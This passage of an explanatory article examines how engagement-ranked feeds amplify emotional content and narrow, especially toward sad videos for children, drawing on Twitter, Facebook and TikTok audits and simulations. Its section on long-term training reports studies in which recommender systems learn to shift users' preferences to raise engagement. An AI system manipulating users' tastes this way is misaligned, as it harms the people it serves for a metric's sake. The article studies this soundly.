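| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
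| Reader's sadness | +0.09 | – |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 | – |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | – |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average personalised tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. For the reader's own sadness, the equivalent figure is only about 54%. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the personalised timeline than with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less of the other three emotions, reasoning that platforms test their feeds for whether users come back.

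The results on preference are more mixed than those on emotion. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the personalised timeline, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, people also rated its tweets slightly higher overall. But their answers about political tweets conflicted with what their behaviour suggested, because they wanted fewer of the ones the algorithm had chosen. The researchers also simulated a timeline ranked by people's answers, and it contained less anger and sadness. The audit is therefore good evidence that ranking by engagement favours emotional posts, but weaker evidence that people generally dislike what it shows them.

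The Twitter audit has other limits as a guide to children's feeds. Its participants came from an online work platform and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They had to consider every tweet, including some they would normally have scrolled past. The audit also compared averages at one moment, so it shows that the personalised timeline was more emotional than the chronological one, but not that sad people got sad tweets. Testing that would take repeated measurements of one account's feed, as in AutoLike, an audit that tracks emotional tone on TikTok.

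In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at how reactions might feed back into the ranking. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked them about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in each post. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the user's own, at −0.15.

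Replies may explain part of the gap. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that clashed with their beliefs. Only 6.8% of the recorded engagements were replies, but Epstein and colleagues note that X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who keeps replying to posts that annoy her may therefore be shown more of them. Epstein told Stanford (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is "easy to measure".

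The study did not test this loop by experiment, and its data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people, who made 961 engagements in total. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats but a small positive one for Republicans. Arguing about politics is also very different from replaying a sad video, though in both cases the system logs a strong reaction as interest, whatever its cause.

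### When Facebook counted an angry face as five likes

Facebook once ranked posts partly by users' expressions of emotion. In 2016 it added five reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". At first it counted each as an ordinary like, as Fortune (2016) reported, so a user who pressed the angry face would get more posts of the kind that had made her angry.

In 2017 Facebook raised the weight of all five reactions to five times that of a like, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* report based on internal documents (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Posts that drew a lot of reactions tended to keep people on Facebook, and the company took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a "greater emotional impression than a like", according to Nieman Lab (2021).

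One Facebook employee warned early on that the weights could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Members of the company's integrity teams, which work on harmful content, also raised concerns about amplifying anger. Managers acted on only some of these warnings.

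Facebook did not single out anger for promotion, though people often retell the story that way. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the fivefold weight applied to "love" and "haha" as well, and criticises the *Post* for moving so quickly to anger. The objection is fair, and it makes the case more useful for understanding feeds because it shows that angry posts could benefit without Facebook's engineers preferring anger. The engineers only had to reward strong feelings in general on a platform where some posts reliably made people furious.

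Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and engagement did not fall, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of the *Post*'s findings. Perhaps anger had never brought in as much engagement as the company assumed, or perhaps comments, shares and other signals kept raising many of the same posts in the feed.

Users pressed these buttons themselves, so Facebook did not have to infer their feelings. A child who scrolls without pressing one gives no such label. Whether companies infer her feelings anyway is a separate question.

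### Do platforms infer how children feel?

Most of the public evidence on matching feelings concerns advertising at one company, Facebook. In a leaked document from 2017, its staff described how to tell when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017) says that the document was labelled "Confidential: Internal Only" and that Facebook confirmed it was genuine. The analysis reportedly drew on posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity. Cabulea's *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (2017) says it covered more than six million young people, and RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017) describes them as Australians and New Zealanders.

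One of its findings was that teenagers posted more about "anticipatory emotions" and "building confidence" early in the week, and more about "reflective emotions" and "achievement broadcasting" at weekends, as Machkovech (2017) reported in *Facebook helped advertisers target teens who feel "worthless"*. An advertiser could use this pattern to decide which day to run a campaign without learning anything about a particular child. Targeting one girl because she feels worthless tonight would require a live estimate of how each user feels, which is much more serious for a company to have.

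In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook said that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state" and that the research had not gone through its usual review process.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017, contradicted this under oath before a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She testified that Facebook could identify when 13-to-17-year-olds were feeling worthless, helpless or like a failure, and that it shared this information with advertisers. She also said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product.

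In her written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) described this "emotional targeting" as widespread throughout her time at the company. She cited a 2016 piece of marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application for working out users' personality traits, including emotional stability, from what they write and do on a social network. Both show that the company was interested in the subject. But the patent application covers emotional stability, which is a lasting trait and not a mood, and companies apply for patents on many things they never build. Brands have also long been given advice about emotion.

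Her testimony carries weight because she gave it under oath and worked closely with senior executives. But she worked on policy, not the advertising software, and her knowledge of the company ends in 2017. Meta called her claims false, according to India TV's *Meta accused of targeting vulnerable teens with ads* (2025). Meta had earlier dismissed her memoir as a mixture of old news and false accusations about its executives.

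A week after the hearing, internal Meta messages came out. Grassley (2025), the Republican senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, quoted them in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. As staff discussed how to respond to the 2017 story, Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president for policy, asked whether it was true that they couldn't confirm that Facebook did not target people by insecurity or how they felt. Rob Sherman, then the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another exchange, an employee mentioned a research topic about young mothers and their emotional state, and called the matter "a slippery slope" because some behavioural targeting did happen.

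Sherman's reply does not establish that Facebook sold access to sad teenagers. He may have meant that it did, or only that nobody could rule it out, for instance because advertisers could roughly target a mood by choosing interests and behaviours associated with it. In the second case, the company's public statement that it offered no "tools" for this could be literally true. Even so, the denial sounded much more certain than the people preparing it were.

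Senators have since obtained a draft presentation on a 2014 Facebook study. According to *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), a release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the study examined which emotional triggers led 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 to spread branded content. Its intended audience included brands and advertising agencies. The senators argue that this appears to contradict the 2017 denial. The study shows that Facebook researched teenagers' emotions for commercial purposes, but not that it had a system for detecting users' moods and selling that information.

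Meta has not disputed that the messages are accurate. In July 2025 it sent Grassley's staff research on Instagram and teenage girls that was already public, and pointed them to a revised policy on requests for new advertising categories. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained in March 2026 that the company had still not fully answered. MLex's *US senator queries Meta on whistleblower firings over youth online privacy* (2026) reported that Grassley asked again that July. The research and the messages are documented, but the live targeting of individual teenagers remains an allegation that Meta denies.

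All of this concerns advertising, not the ranking of ordinary posts. An advertiser has an obvious use for a category such as "insecure", but a feed's ranking model only has to predict accurately what the user will do next.

Researchers have nonetheless built recommenders that do use emotion, many of them for music. Listeners enter their mood, or the system estimates it from text, voice, facial expression or heart rate. The system then uses the mood as an input alongside the listening history. This approach makes most sense when behaviour reveals little, such as when someone has opened the app but hasn't yet played a song.

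A short-video platform may have less to gain from estimating mood, because it gets a fresh response every few seconds. The estimate would improve the ranking only if it added something those responses did not already show. In the invented example above, two replays were enough to identify a group of teenagers, 90% of whom felt low.

A company could also build a rough measure of mood without setting out to detect emotion. If it labels videos by theme, as TikTok's plan to break up runs of sad ones seems to require, it can count how many sad videos a child finishes in an evening. Engineers might call that count a measure of content variety and never describe it as an estimate of how she feels. They could use it to find her another sad video or to stop the run, depending on what the company had told them to improve.

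## Why would a feed narrow over time?

A feed can narrow because the system learns from behaviour that its own earlier choices helped to produce. The app shows a child some videos, and her responses shape what it shows her next. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a post by Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) about their research at Facebook, describes how this feedback loop makes recommendations "increasingly customized".

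The loop may also narrow the feed, depending on how the system treats small differences in her behaviour and on whether watching a topic makes her want more of it or less.

### Learning only from what the app has shown

Because the log covers only what the app has shown, an unlucky start can permanently hide an interest. Suppose a girl would finish 60% of pottery clips and 50% of football clips. The app shows her one of each, then always picks the topic with the higher completion rate. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that she skips the pottery clip and finishes the football clip, which gives pottery a rate of zero and football a rate of one. Football's rate will drop towards 50% as she watches more, but it can never reach zero, so the app never shows her pottery again and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

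Real systems explore more than this and use data from other users, so one skip matters less. Still, a short burst of behaviour can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for a social purpose. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender system learned from that, and the change in engagement outlasted the campaign. The mix of categories in users' feeds also shifted, which helped the researchers distinguish the system's learning from the campaign's persuasion of users.

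The effect of early luck may not be permanent, though. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, model users choosing among competing channels. If quality plays no part and popular channels attract more users, everyone eventually chooses the same channel. If every channel has some quality of its own, one can dominate for a long time, but another eventually replaces it. The model describes a whole population's choices, but if a single feed behaves similarly, it may stay on one topic for weeks and then switch to another.

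### How a small lead grows

In a hypothetical feed, sad clips start at 10% of what a child sees and football clips at 90%. She finishes 60% of the sad clips and 50% of the football clips. After each round, the system multiplies each topic's share by its completion rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

In the first round, sad clips get 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 and football gets 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. The new sad share is 0.06 ÷ 0.51, or about 12%. Every round multiplies the ratio of sad clips to football by 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2, so after *n* rounds the ratio is

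(1/9) × 1.2<sup>*n*</sup>

Sad clips overtake football in round 13. The table shows the share of the feed that sad clips take up under this rule, and under two versions in which the app reserves a fifth of the slots and splits them evenly between the two topics.

| Round | No reserved slots | A fifth reserved | A fifth reserved, and the system learns from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% | 18% |
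| 5 | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| 10 | 41% | 43% | 62% |
| 20 | 81% | 75% | 66% |
| 30 | 96% | 87% | 66% |

The child's tastes have not changed by round 30, and she would still finish half of any football clips she saw. The feed narrows only because a rule keeps compounding a ten-point difference.

Reserving slots lowers the sad share at round 20 only from 81% to 75%, because the system fills the rest of the feed as before. In the last column, the system calculates the next round's shares from every clip it displayed, including those in the reserved slots. The sad share then levels off at about 66%, but it rises much faster at first, because the extra sad clips quickly provide evidence that she finishes more of them.

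No platform is likely to use exactly this rule. A real system ranks individual videos, and a child's completion rates vary from day to day. The example also assumes that her interest in sad clips doesn't change over time.

### When interest itself runs to an extreme

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that tastes stay fixed. It represents a user's interest in item *a* at step *t* as a number, *μ*<sub>t</sub>(*a*), which is positive if she is interested and negative if she is not. An item can be a single video or a category, such as sad clips. Each time the system shows her the item, her response may change her interest in it.

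To measure how far her interests have moved from where they began, they use

‖*μ*<sub>t</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>‖ = √ Σ (*μ*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) − *μ*<sub>0</sub>(*a*))²

where the sum covers all the items. They then define two kinds of runaway interest:

- Interest is *weakly degenerate* if this distance is certain to pass every limit at some point, even if it comes back in between.
- Interest is *strongly degenerate* if the distance is certain to grow past every limit and stay there.

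Jiang and colleagues prove conditions sufficient for each kind of degeneracy when the system keeps showing the same item forever, though interest can also run away without meeting them. Weak degeneracy follows if there is some threshold of interest above which the next showing always has some chance of raising her interest, and below which it always has some chance of lowering it. Even an interest that usually drifts back to normal can meet this condition and become weakly degenerate, because an unlikely run of upward steps will eventually happen if the process never stops.

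The proof of strong degeneracy also assumes that each showing can change interest by only a limited amount. It further assumes that when interest is already very high or very low, each showing pushes it further in the same direction, on average by at least some fixed amount.

A version without chance makes the difference easier to see:

*μ*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 + *k*)*μ*<sub>t</sub> + *b*

Here *k* is the effect of current interest on future interest, and *b* is a constant push. If *k* is above 0, interest moves exponentially away from the balance point, −*b*/*k*, unless it starts there. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at that point.

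Suppose that *b* is 0 and that two children start with an interest, *μ*, of 0.5 in sad clips. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*μ*</sup>), which is 62% for both children. After the same 20 sad clips, the probability is 97% for a child with *k* = 0.1 but 52% for a child with *k* = −0.1, who is now almost indifferent to them.

In the simulations, a recommender showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. If she clicked on an item, her interest in it moved slightly in one direction, and if she didn't, it moved in the other. Jiang and colleagues compared a random recommender with two learning algorithms that explore and two "oracles" with perfect information. The user's interests became extreme under all five, though slowly under the random one. The other four soon concentrated on five items. The fastest was an oracle that always chose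 the items in which interest moved most quickly, so a more accurate system can narrow a feed sooner.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly, and that they treated items as independent of one another. Their simulations also assume that interest reinforces itself, so they show what would follow if a child's interest in sad clips behaved that way, but not whether it does.

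### Similar videos and other users

On a real platform, a response to one sad clip changes the predictions for others. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that treating items as independent ignores the basic idea of collaborative filtering. Their model uses matrix factorisation and updates the user's embedding after each response.

In this model, a user likes an item slightly more than the system predicts if its score is positive, and slightly less if the score is negative. Kalimeris and colleagues call this difference drift and give it the shape *z*e<sup>−*z*²</sup>, where *z* is the item's score. Drift is therefore strongest for fairly mild preferences and fades as they become settled.

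Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user and the system can stop changing each other only if the user's embedding is all zeros, meaning she has no preferences, and even that point is unstable. From any other starting point, the embedding gets longer with every update, and in their simulations the predictions move towards certainty that she will like some items and dislike others. Users who drift more end up with narrower feeds. A child whose tastes are still forming may drift more than an adult, but the model contains no data on age.

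Another simulation included a rare type of item, which made up between 0.1% and 1% of the supply, and users who initially leaned towards it. The probability of showing them this type kept rising, however rare it was. More common items that matched the user's leaning acted as a "bridge" to the rare ones. Breakup videos might lead a child to rarer and darker material in the same way, although the simulated items were only lists of numbers.

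Feeds can also become more like one another. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared each user with the one the system considered most similar, and measured what share of the items chosen by either user had been chosen by both. When the system trained only once, this overlap rose slightly above the level ideal recommendations would produce, then fell back. When the system retrained every round on behaviour it had influenced, the overlap kept rising and users gained nothing from it. Users who benefited least tended to have the most overlap.

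This differs from one child's feed losing variety, but it could affect her too. If the system treats her as a typical sad teenager, her feed may come to match what such teenagers watch and lose what was specific to her.

How much feeds converge depends on the simulation's settings. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) found that a measure of the differences between users fell by only 1.75% over 50 simulated rounds at a realistic setting, while random recommendations increased it by 4.5%. The lists users received did not become more alike.

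In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening as the starting point for simulations of eight recommender systems. They ran each system for two simulated years, retraining it monthly, and varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. By the end, the more often Last.fm users followed recommendations, the more evenly they had spread their listening. The effect was mild on Amazon. Many earlier studies made only this kind of comparison and concluded that recommendations broaden people's tastes.

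But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed the same simulated users over time, individual variety fell at every level of recommender use, even among users who never took a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When these users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from their own past choices, which builds habit into the model. People also buy the same coffee and replay the same artist far more often than a feed repeats a video. The study is therefore better evidence about how to measure narrowing than about how much narrowing TikTok causes.

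### What works against narrowing

The simplest limit on narrowing is boredom. In the illustrative example, sad clips take up more of the feed only because the child finishes a larger share of them than of football clips. If her completion rate for sad clips fell to 50% by the time they filled half the feed, their share would stop growing there. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) used language models to simulate 20 viewers of short videos. Their feeds narrowed over time, and the researchers suggested boredom as a reason they narrowed less at some category levels than at others. But a language model's imitation of boredom is weak evidence about a child's boredom. A worried child may also keep watching clips long after she has stopped enjoying them.

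Users can also deliberately resist a feed's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that people who know a feed is influencing them can limit the change in their opinions by consuming less of what it recommends. To do this, a child would have to notice the influence and respond by consuming less.

Evidence conflicts on how well a feed responds to users' efforts to change it. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020), Noordeh, Levin and colleagues simulated film recommendations and found that once a user's recommendations had narrowed, she could hardly widen them by changing her own ratings. TikTok seems more responsive. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit using controlled accounts, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for an account that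 kept watching them and 16% for one that signalled disinterest through its behaviour alone. With explicit signals, the share of cooking videos was not significantly different from that of a non-personalised account. The Bristol teenagers, by contrast, found that "Not interested" did little, but they were dealing with upsetting material, which may be harder to skip than cooking videos.

Changing tastes help for a similar reason. A low mood often passes, and a system that gives more weight to recent behaviour can adapt to a child's recovery as quickly as it adapted to her low mood. But if she opens the app only when she feels low, the system has no data from her better moods to learn from.

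Exploration has a less predictable effect. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the choices of one of their oracles, and a small amount made interests become extreme faster. The noise happened to bring up items in which interest grew quickly, and the system then kept choosing them. Larger amounts slowed the process. In the illustrative table, the reserved slots also speed up the early rise in sad clips when the system learns from those slots.

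How far a feed narrows also depends on the supply of new videos. A child who likes beekeeping may run out of new beekeeping videos, since apps such as X filter out posts that a user has already seen. Jiang and colleagues found that a steady flow of new items can prevent runaway interest, because the system doesn't have to keep showing the same ones. Large platforms have that flow, but if a child is drawn to sad clips as a category, new uploads only give the feed more of them to show. The simulated items in Kalimeris and colleagues' model never ran out, which may be realistic for sad clips but not for beekeeping videos.

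Other people's tastes can pull a feed back towards the mainstream. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) models users who choose among recommendations based on their own preferences. Extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few of these users, so a system that recommends what similar users have watched can end up showing such topics less. This protects a sad child when similar users watch a wide range of videos, but it does little when those users are also sad.

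Platforms can also set rules that add variety to a feed. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), occasionally recommending something that differs from a user's current opinions weakens the loop, but engineers have to balance this against engagement.

### Finding an interest or changing it

When a feed fills with sad clips, the child may already have been interested in them, or the feed may have created or strengthened that interest. In the illustrative example, the interest was already there, since the child's completion rates never change. Under the models by Jiang and colleagues and by Kalimeris and colleagues, her tastes would change as she watched. The log could look much the same either way, because both processes produce a growing number of finished sad clips.

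A company could test whether a child's responses changed as her feed narrowed by inserting a few randomly chosen clips into the feed throughout the month. If she finishes 60% of the random sad clips in both the first and fourth weeks, the feed has changed but her response to sad clips has not. If she finishes 80% in the fourth week, something about her has changed, though a quarrel at school could be the cause. To isolate the feed's effect, the company would need to compare her with similar children randomly assigned to a different feed.

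Resetting the app removes a mistaken guess about what a child likes. But if her tastes have changed, a reset does not change them back, and her behaviour may soon lead the system to recommend the same things again.

Evidence from real platforms is suggestive at best. In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, and found signs in users' clicks that repeated exposure reinforced their interests. The signs were weaker in users' purchases. If a video app had a similar gap, clicks and watch time would exaggerate how much a child's considered preferences had changed.

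Kalimeris and colleagues tested an intervention on Facebook users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week. They put 37,000 people in each of two groups and, for one group, multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, that group saw less and less of this material, while its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the ranking had been showing these users so much borderline content that it reduced their engagement. The researchers measured what people saw and did, not what they wanted, so the result does not show that the earlier feed had changed their tastes.

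### Why long-term training could reward a change in taste

In the process described so far, any change in taste is a side effect of a system that predicts the next response. If a system is instead trained on long-term results, such as whether users return next month, the training could favor recommendations that change users' tastes.

Suppose, in another invented case, that a child watches football for 5 minutes a day. If the app showed her celebrity feuds instead, she would watch for only 3 minutes a day for the first five days, then get hooked and watch for 8. A system that maximises each day's viewing keeps showing football and gets 150 minutes in a 30-day month. One that maximises the month's total switches to feuds and gets (5 × 3) + (25 × 8) = 215 minutes. To do this, it only has to learn that showing feuds is followed by higher totals, and it needs no concept of manipulation. The totals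 would be the same if she had come to love chess instead, so the incentive can produce good changes as well as bad ones.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can improve its predictions by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. It can do the latter by changing the users themselves or the mix of people who stay. An incentive to change users may exist but remain hidden, meaning that the system does not act on it. This can happen when training rewards only the current prediction, so later benefits don't count.

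A change in the training method can reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news feed in which putting an article first increased users' interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. They trained some of the recommenders in groups of 20, replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best at regular intervals. Recommenders were still judged on accuracy, but the copying favoured those whose earlier choices had made users more predictable. Users' interests changed faster and further than with ordinary training, but only when the recommenders were more than 60% accurate.

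Krueger and colleagues' experiment shows that training can exploit a feed's influence on users. It does not show that this influence exists, because they built it into the toy feed. A company that tests several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the best retention is also selecting winners over time. The company might unintentionally reveal the same incentive, though the experiment did not test this.

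*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-term and long-term training on simulated users. The users' preferences could change, and some preferences made their choices easier to predict than others. One recommender was trained on users' immediate responses, and another used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its total reward over a series of actions.

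The researchers scored the chosen content by users' preferences at the time and by their initial preferences. They also trained a third recommender with reinforcement learning, but reduced its reward for shifting users' preferences away from their initial ones or from those that random recommendations would have produced.

| Training | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences |
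|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term reward with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, using content that users would have found worthless at the start. Short-term training moved users in the same direction, but not as far. Judged by engagement alone, the long-term system would have looked like the best of the three.

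Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the incentive would be visible, and that real users are more complicated. They also say that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

Companies train real systems on longer-term goals. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a model for Spotify's recommendations that estimates both whether a listener will try a podcast or playlist and how strongly she will form a recurring habit with it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest uses rewards for longer-term engagement on several parts of its service. One of these rewards favours recommendations that lead people beyond their established interests, and in live tests the set of rewards improved measures of engagement and retention. Long-term training can therefore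 widen a feed if variety brings people back.

Neither system is evidence that a platform has learned to shift its users' preferences in order to keep them. Retention would rise whether Spotify had found a podcast that suited a listener or had gradually changed her tastes to suit the podcast. The 2026 campaign experiment comes closer to showing such a shift, because it randomised real users and traced a lasting change in engagement to the recommender's learning. But a campaign started that change, not a system trained to seek it, and better matching could explain much of the effect. The incentive to change users is well established in theory and in simulations designed to contain it, but its effect on children's tastes has not been measured.

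## How quickly and how far do real feeds narrow?

Simulations show how a feed could narrow. To find out whether real feeds do, researchers need records of what an app showed and how the user responded. Platforms have those records but seldom share them, so outside researchers either create their own accounts or ask users for their histories.

### Scripted accounts and donated histories

A sock-puppet audit uses accounts that researchers control. To test whether lingering on sad videos fills a feed with them, a researcher could open two new accounts in the same place on the same day. One account plays every sad video to the end and skips the rest, while the other skips everything. Software records each video and labels its topic, and the researcher compares the two feeds. Because the accounts differ only in their behaviour, any difference between the feeds larger than chance is the platform's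 response to it.

Feeds can differ greatly by chance, though. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) compared the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically, and the feeds scored only 10% on a measure of hashtag overlap. A comparison of only two accounts is therefore weak evidence.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* describes a closer comparison, using cloned accounts. The researchers recorded the messages the TikTok app sent about one account's viewing, then sent matching messages on behalf of new accounts that had watched nothing. TikTok gave four clones about as many cooking videos as it gave the original. By making the clones behave differently from one another, researchers can then see the counterfactual, which is what the same account would have received if it had acted otherwise.

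In a data donation study, real users download their records from a platform and give them to researchers. European data protection law entitles people to such a copy. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) describes a tool that lets TikTok users anonymise and edit their files before sending them. A viewing history lists a link and a time for each video, so researchers can usually estimate how long someone watched a video from the gap between its entry and the next.

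Donated histories record months of real use, including during bad moods and late at night, but there is no comparison feed, so researchers cannot separate the ranking model's effect from that of the user's own searches and choices. They also cannot look up videos that are no longer on the platform, which probably include some of the worst.

### How fast a feed picks up an interest

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 bots between June and August 2024 through connections that appeared to be in the United States. A third of the bots were assigned an interest in gaming, a third in food and a third in both. Most watched about 500 videos a day for roughly a week. The researchers used a language model to check each video's description and hashtags for a match with the bot's assigned interest. The bot liked matching videos, rewatched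 them one to three times and followed their creators. It skipped other videos after playing 5–10% of them.

| Bots' interest | Average number of videos before amplification began | Share of all videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 65.7 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Gaming and food | 93.2 | 67.2% |

A statistical test marked the start of amplification by detecting a jump in matching videos. For most bots, the jump came within the first 200 videos, which Baumann and colleagues equate to about an hour and a half of browsing.

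TikTok removed the bots that were supposed to have no interests, so the audit lacks a neutral baseline. Baumann and colleagues compared each bot's feed with its own early videos and with the feeds of bots that had the other interest. The differences are too large for the missing baseline to matter much. In the first four gaming runs they list, food videos made up 2.5% to 3.6% of the gaming bots' feeds, compared with 52.3% of the food bots' feeds.

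After the jump, the feeds levelled off well short of containing only one topic. The gaming bots' next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other kind. So TikTok was mixing in other material at a steady rate of about one video in three, without long runs on one topic.

The bots with two interests treated gaming and food identically, but their feeds settled at about 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% other videos. One interest can therefore take up more of a feed than another even when the user responds to both in the same way. Baumann and colleagues suggest that this may be because some topics have more videos available or are easier for the system to recognise.

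Baumann and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different hashtags a bot had seen by the total number it had seen. This ratio fell throughout the experiment, as it would in almost any feed, because common hashtags repeat. Comparing bots is more informative. Those with more matching videos had lower ratios, with correlations of −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both. But gaming videos tend to share gaming hashtags, so the two measures partly capture the same thing.

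A feed can adapt quickly without likes or follows. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it and then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those that matched and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

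The researchers then had clones of these accounts reject their topic for 200 videos before some of them started watching it again. They counted a relapse if an account that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than one that kept rejecting it. When the clones had rejected the topic by skipping videos, cooking relapsed in all five runs, fitness in four and betting in two. When they had pressed "Not interested" instead, cooking and fitness each relapsed in two runs and betting in one. A child who clears breakup videos from her feed might therefore bring them back by watching a few more, although the audit did not test sad topics.

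### Steering a feed towards sadness

In *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025), researchers tried to steer TikTok's feed by emotional tone as well as topic. They designed a program to learn by trial and error which actions brought the feed closest to a chosen target. Because that learning would have taken thousands of videos per test, and TikTok's bot detection got in the way, they ran the experiments with a simpler rule. The program liked a video if a classifier was confident enough that it matched the target, and skipped it otherwise. Once the program had seen at least 100 videos and liked four of the last ten, it scrolled through 50 more without liking any.

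Le and colleagues ran eight experiments of about 150 videos each, including a control that only scrolled. The feed showed about three times as many matching videos as the control when the target was pets, and about twice as many when it was sports. When the target was sad videos on any subject, the feed did not differ discernibly from the control.

The feed did narrow when an account liked sad videos on a particular topic. The account that liked sad videos about mental health had received twice as many of them as the control by about the 125th video, when it reached its target, and three times as many by the end of the run. The videos covered subjects including body image, bereavement, depression and self-harm.

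Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok personalises by topic more than by tone. That would fit with collaborative filtering, because a sad video about a lost dog and one about an exam may have different audiences. If so, a feed would follow a sad child's mood mainly through subjects such as loneliness and breakups. She would probably notice little difference, since she is likely to linger on those subjects.

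The experiments used only one account for each target, so chance could account for some of the differences. The classifier also made mistakes, getting the topic right for 81% and the tone right for 78% of 126 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand. The program stopped liking videos just after several matches had appeared close together, so the count at that point was likely to look high. The later videos are a fairer test, and the account continued to receive sad mental-health videos while it was skipping everything.

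Donated viewing histories also suggest that mental-health videos are hard to get rid of. The *Washington Post* collected histories from nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos. The results appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025). For each video on a topic, the reporters compared how many of the previous 50 videos and the next 50 were on that topic, separately for videos that users watched almost to the end and videos that they skipped. On average, it took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of watching one mental-health video, compared with 1.3 for a video about cats or politics.

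TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its system works. The analysis also cannot separate the feed's response from the user's state of mind, since someone who finishes a video about depression may be searching for others that week. The "mental health" category includes both sad videos and cheerful tips about living with ADHD. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the *Post* on related research, suggested that a topic may become sticky because people want it only some of the time.

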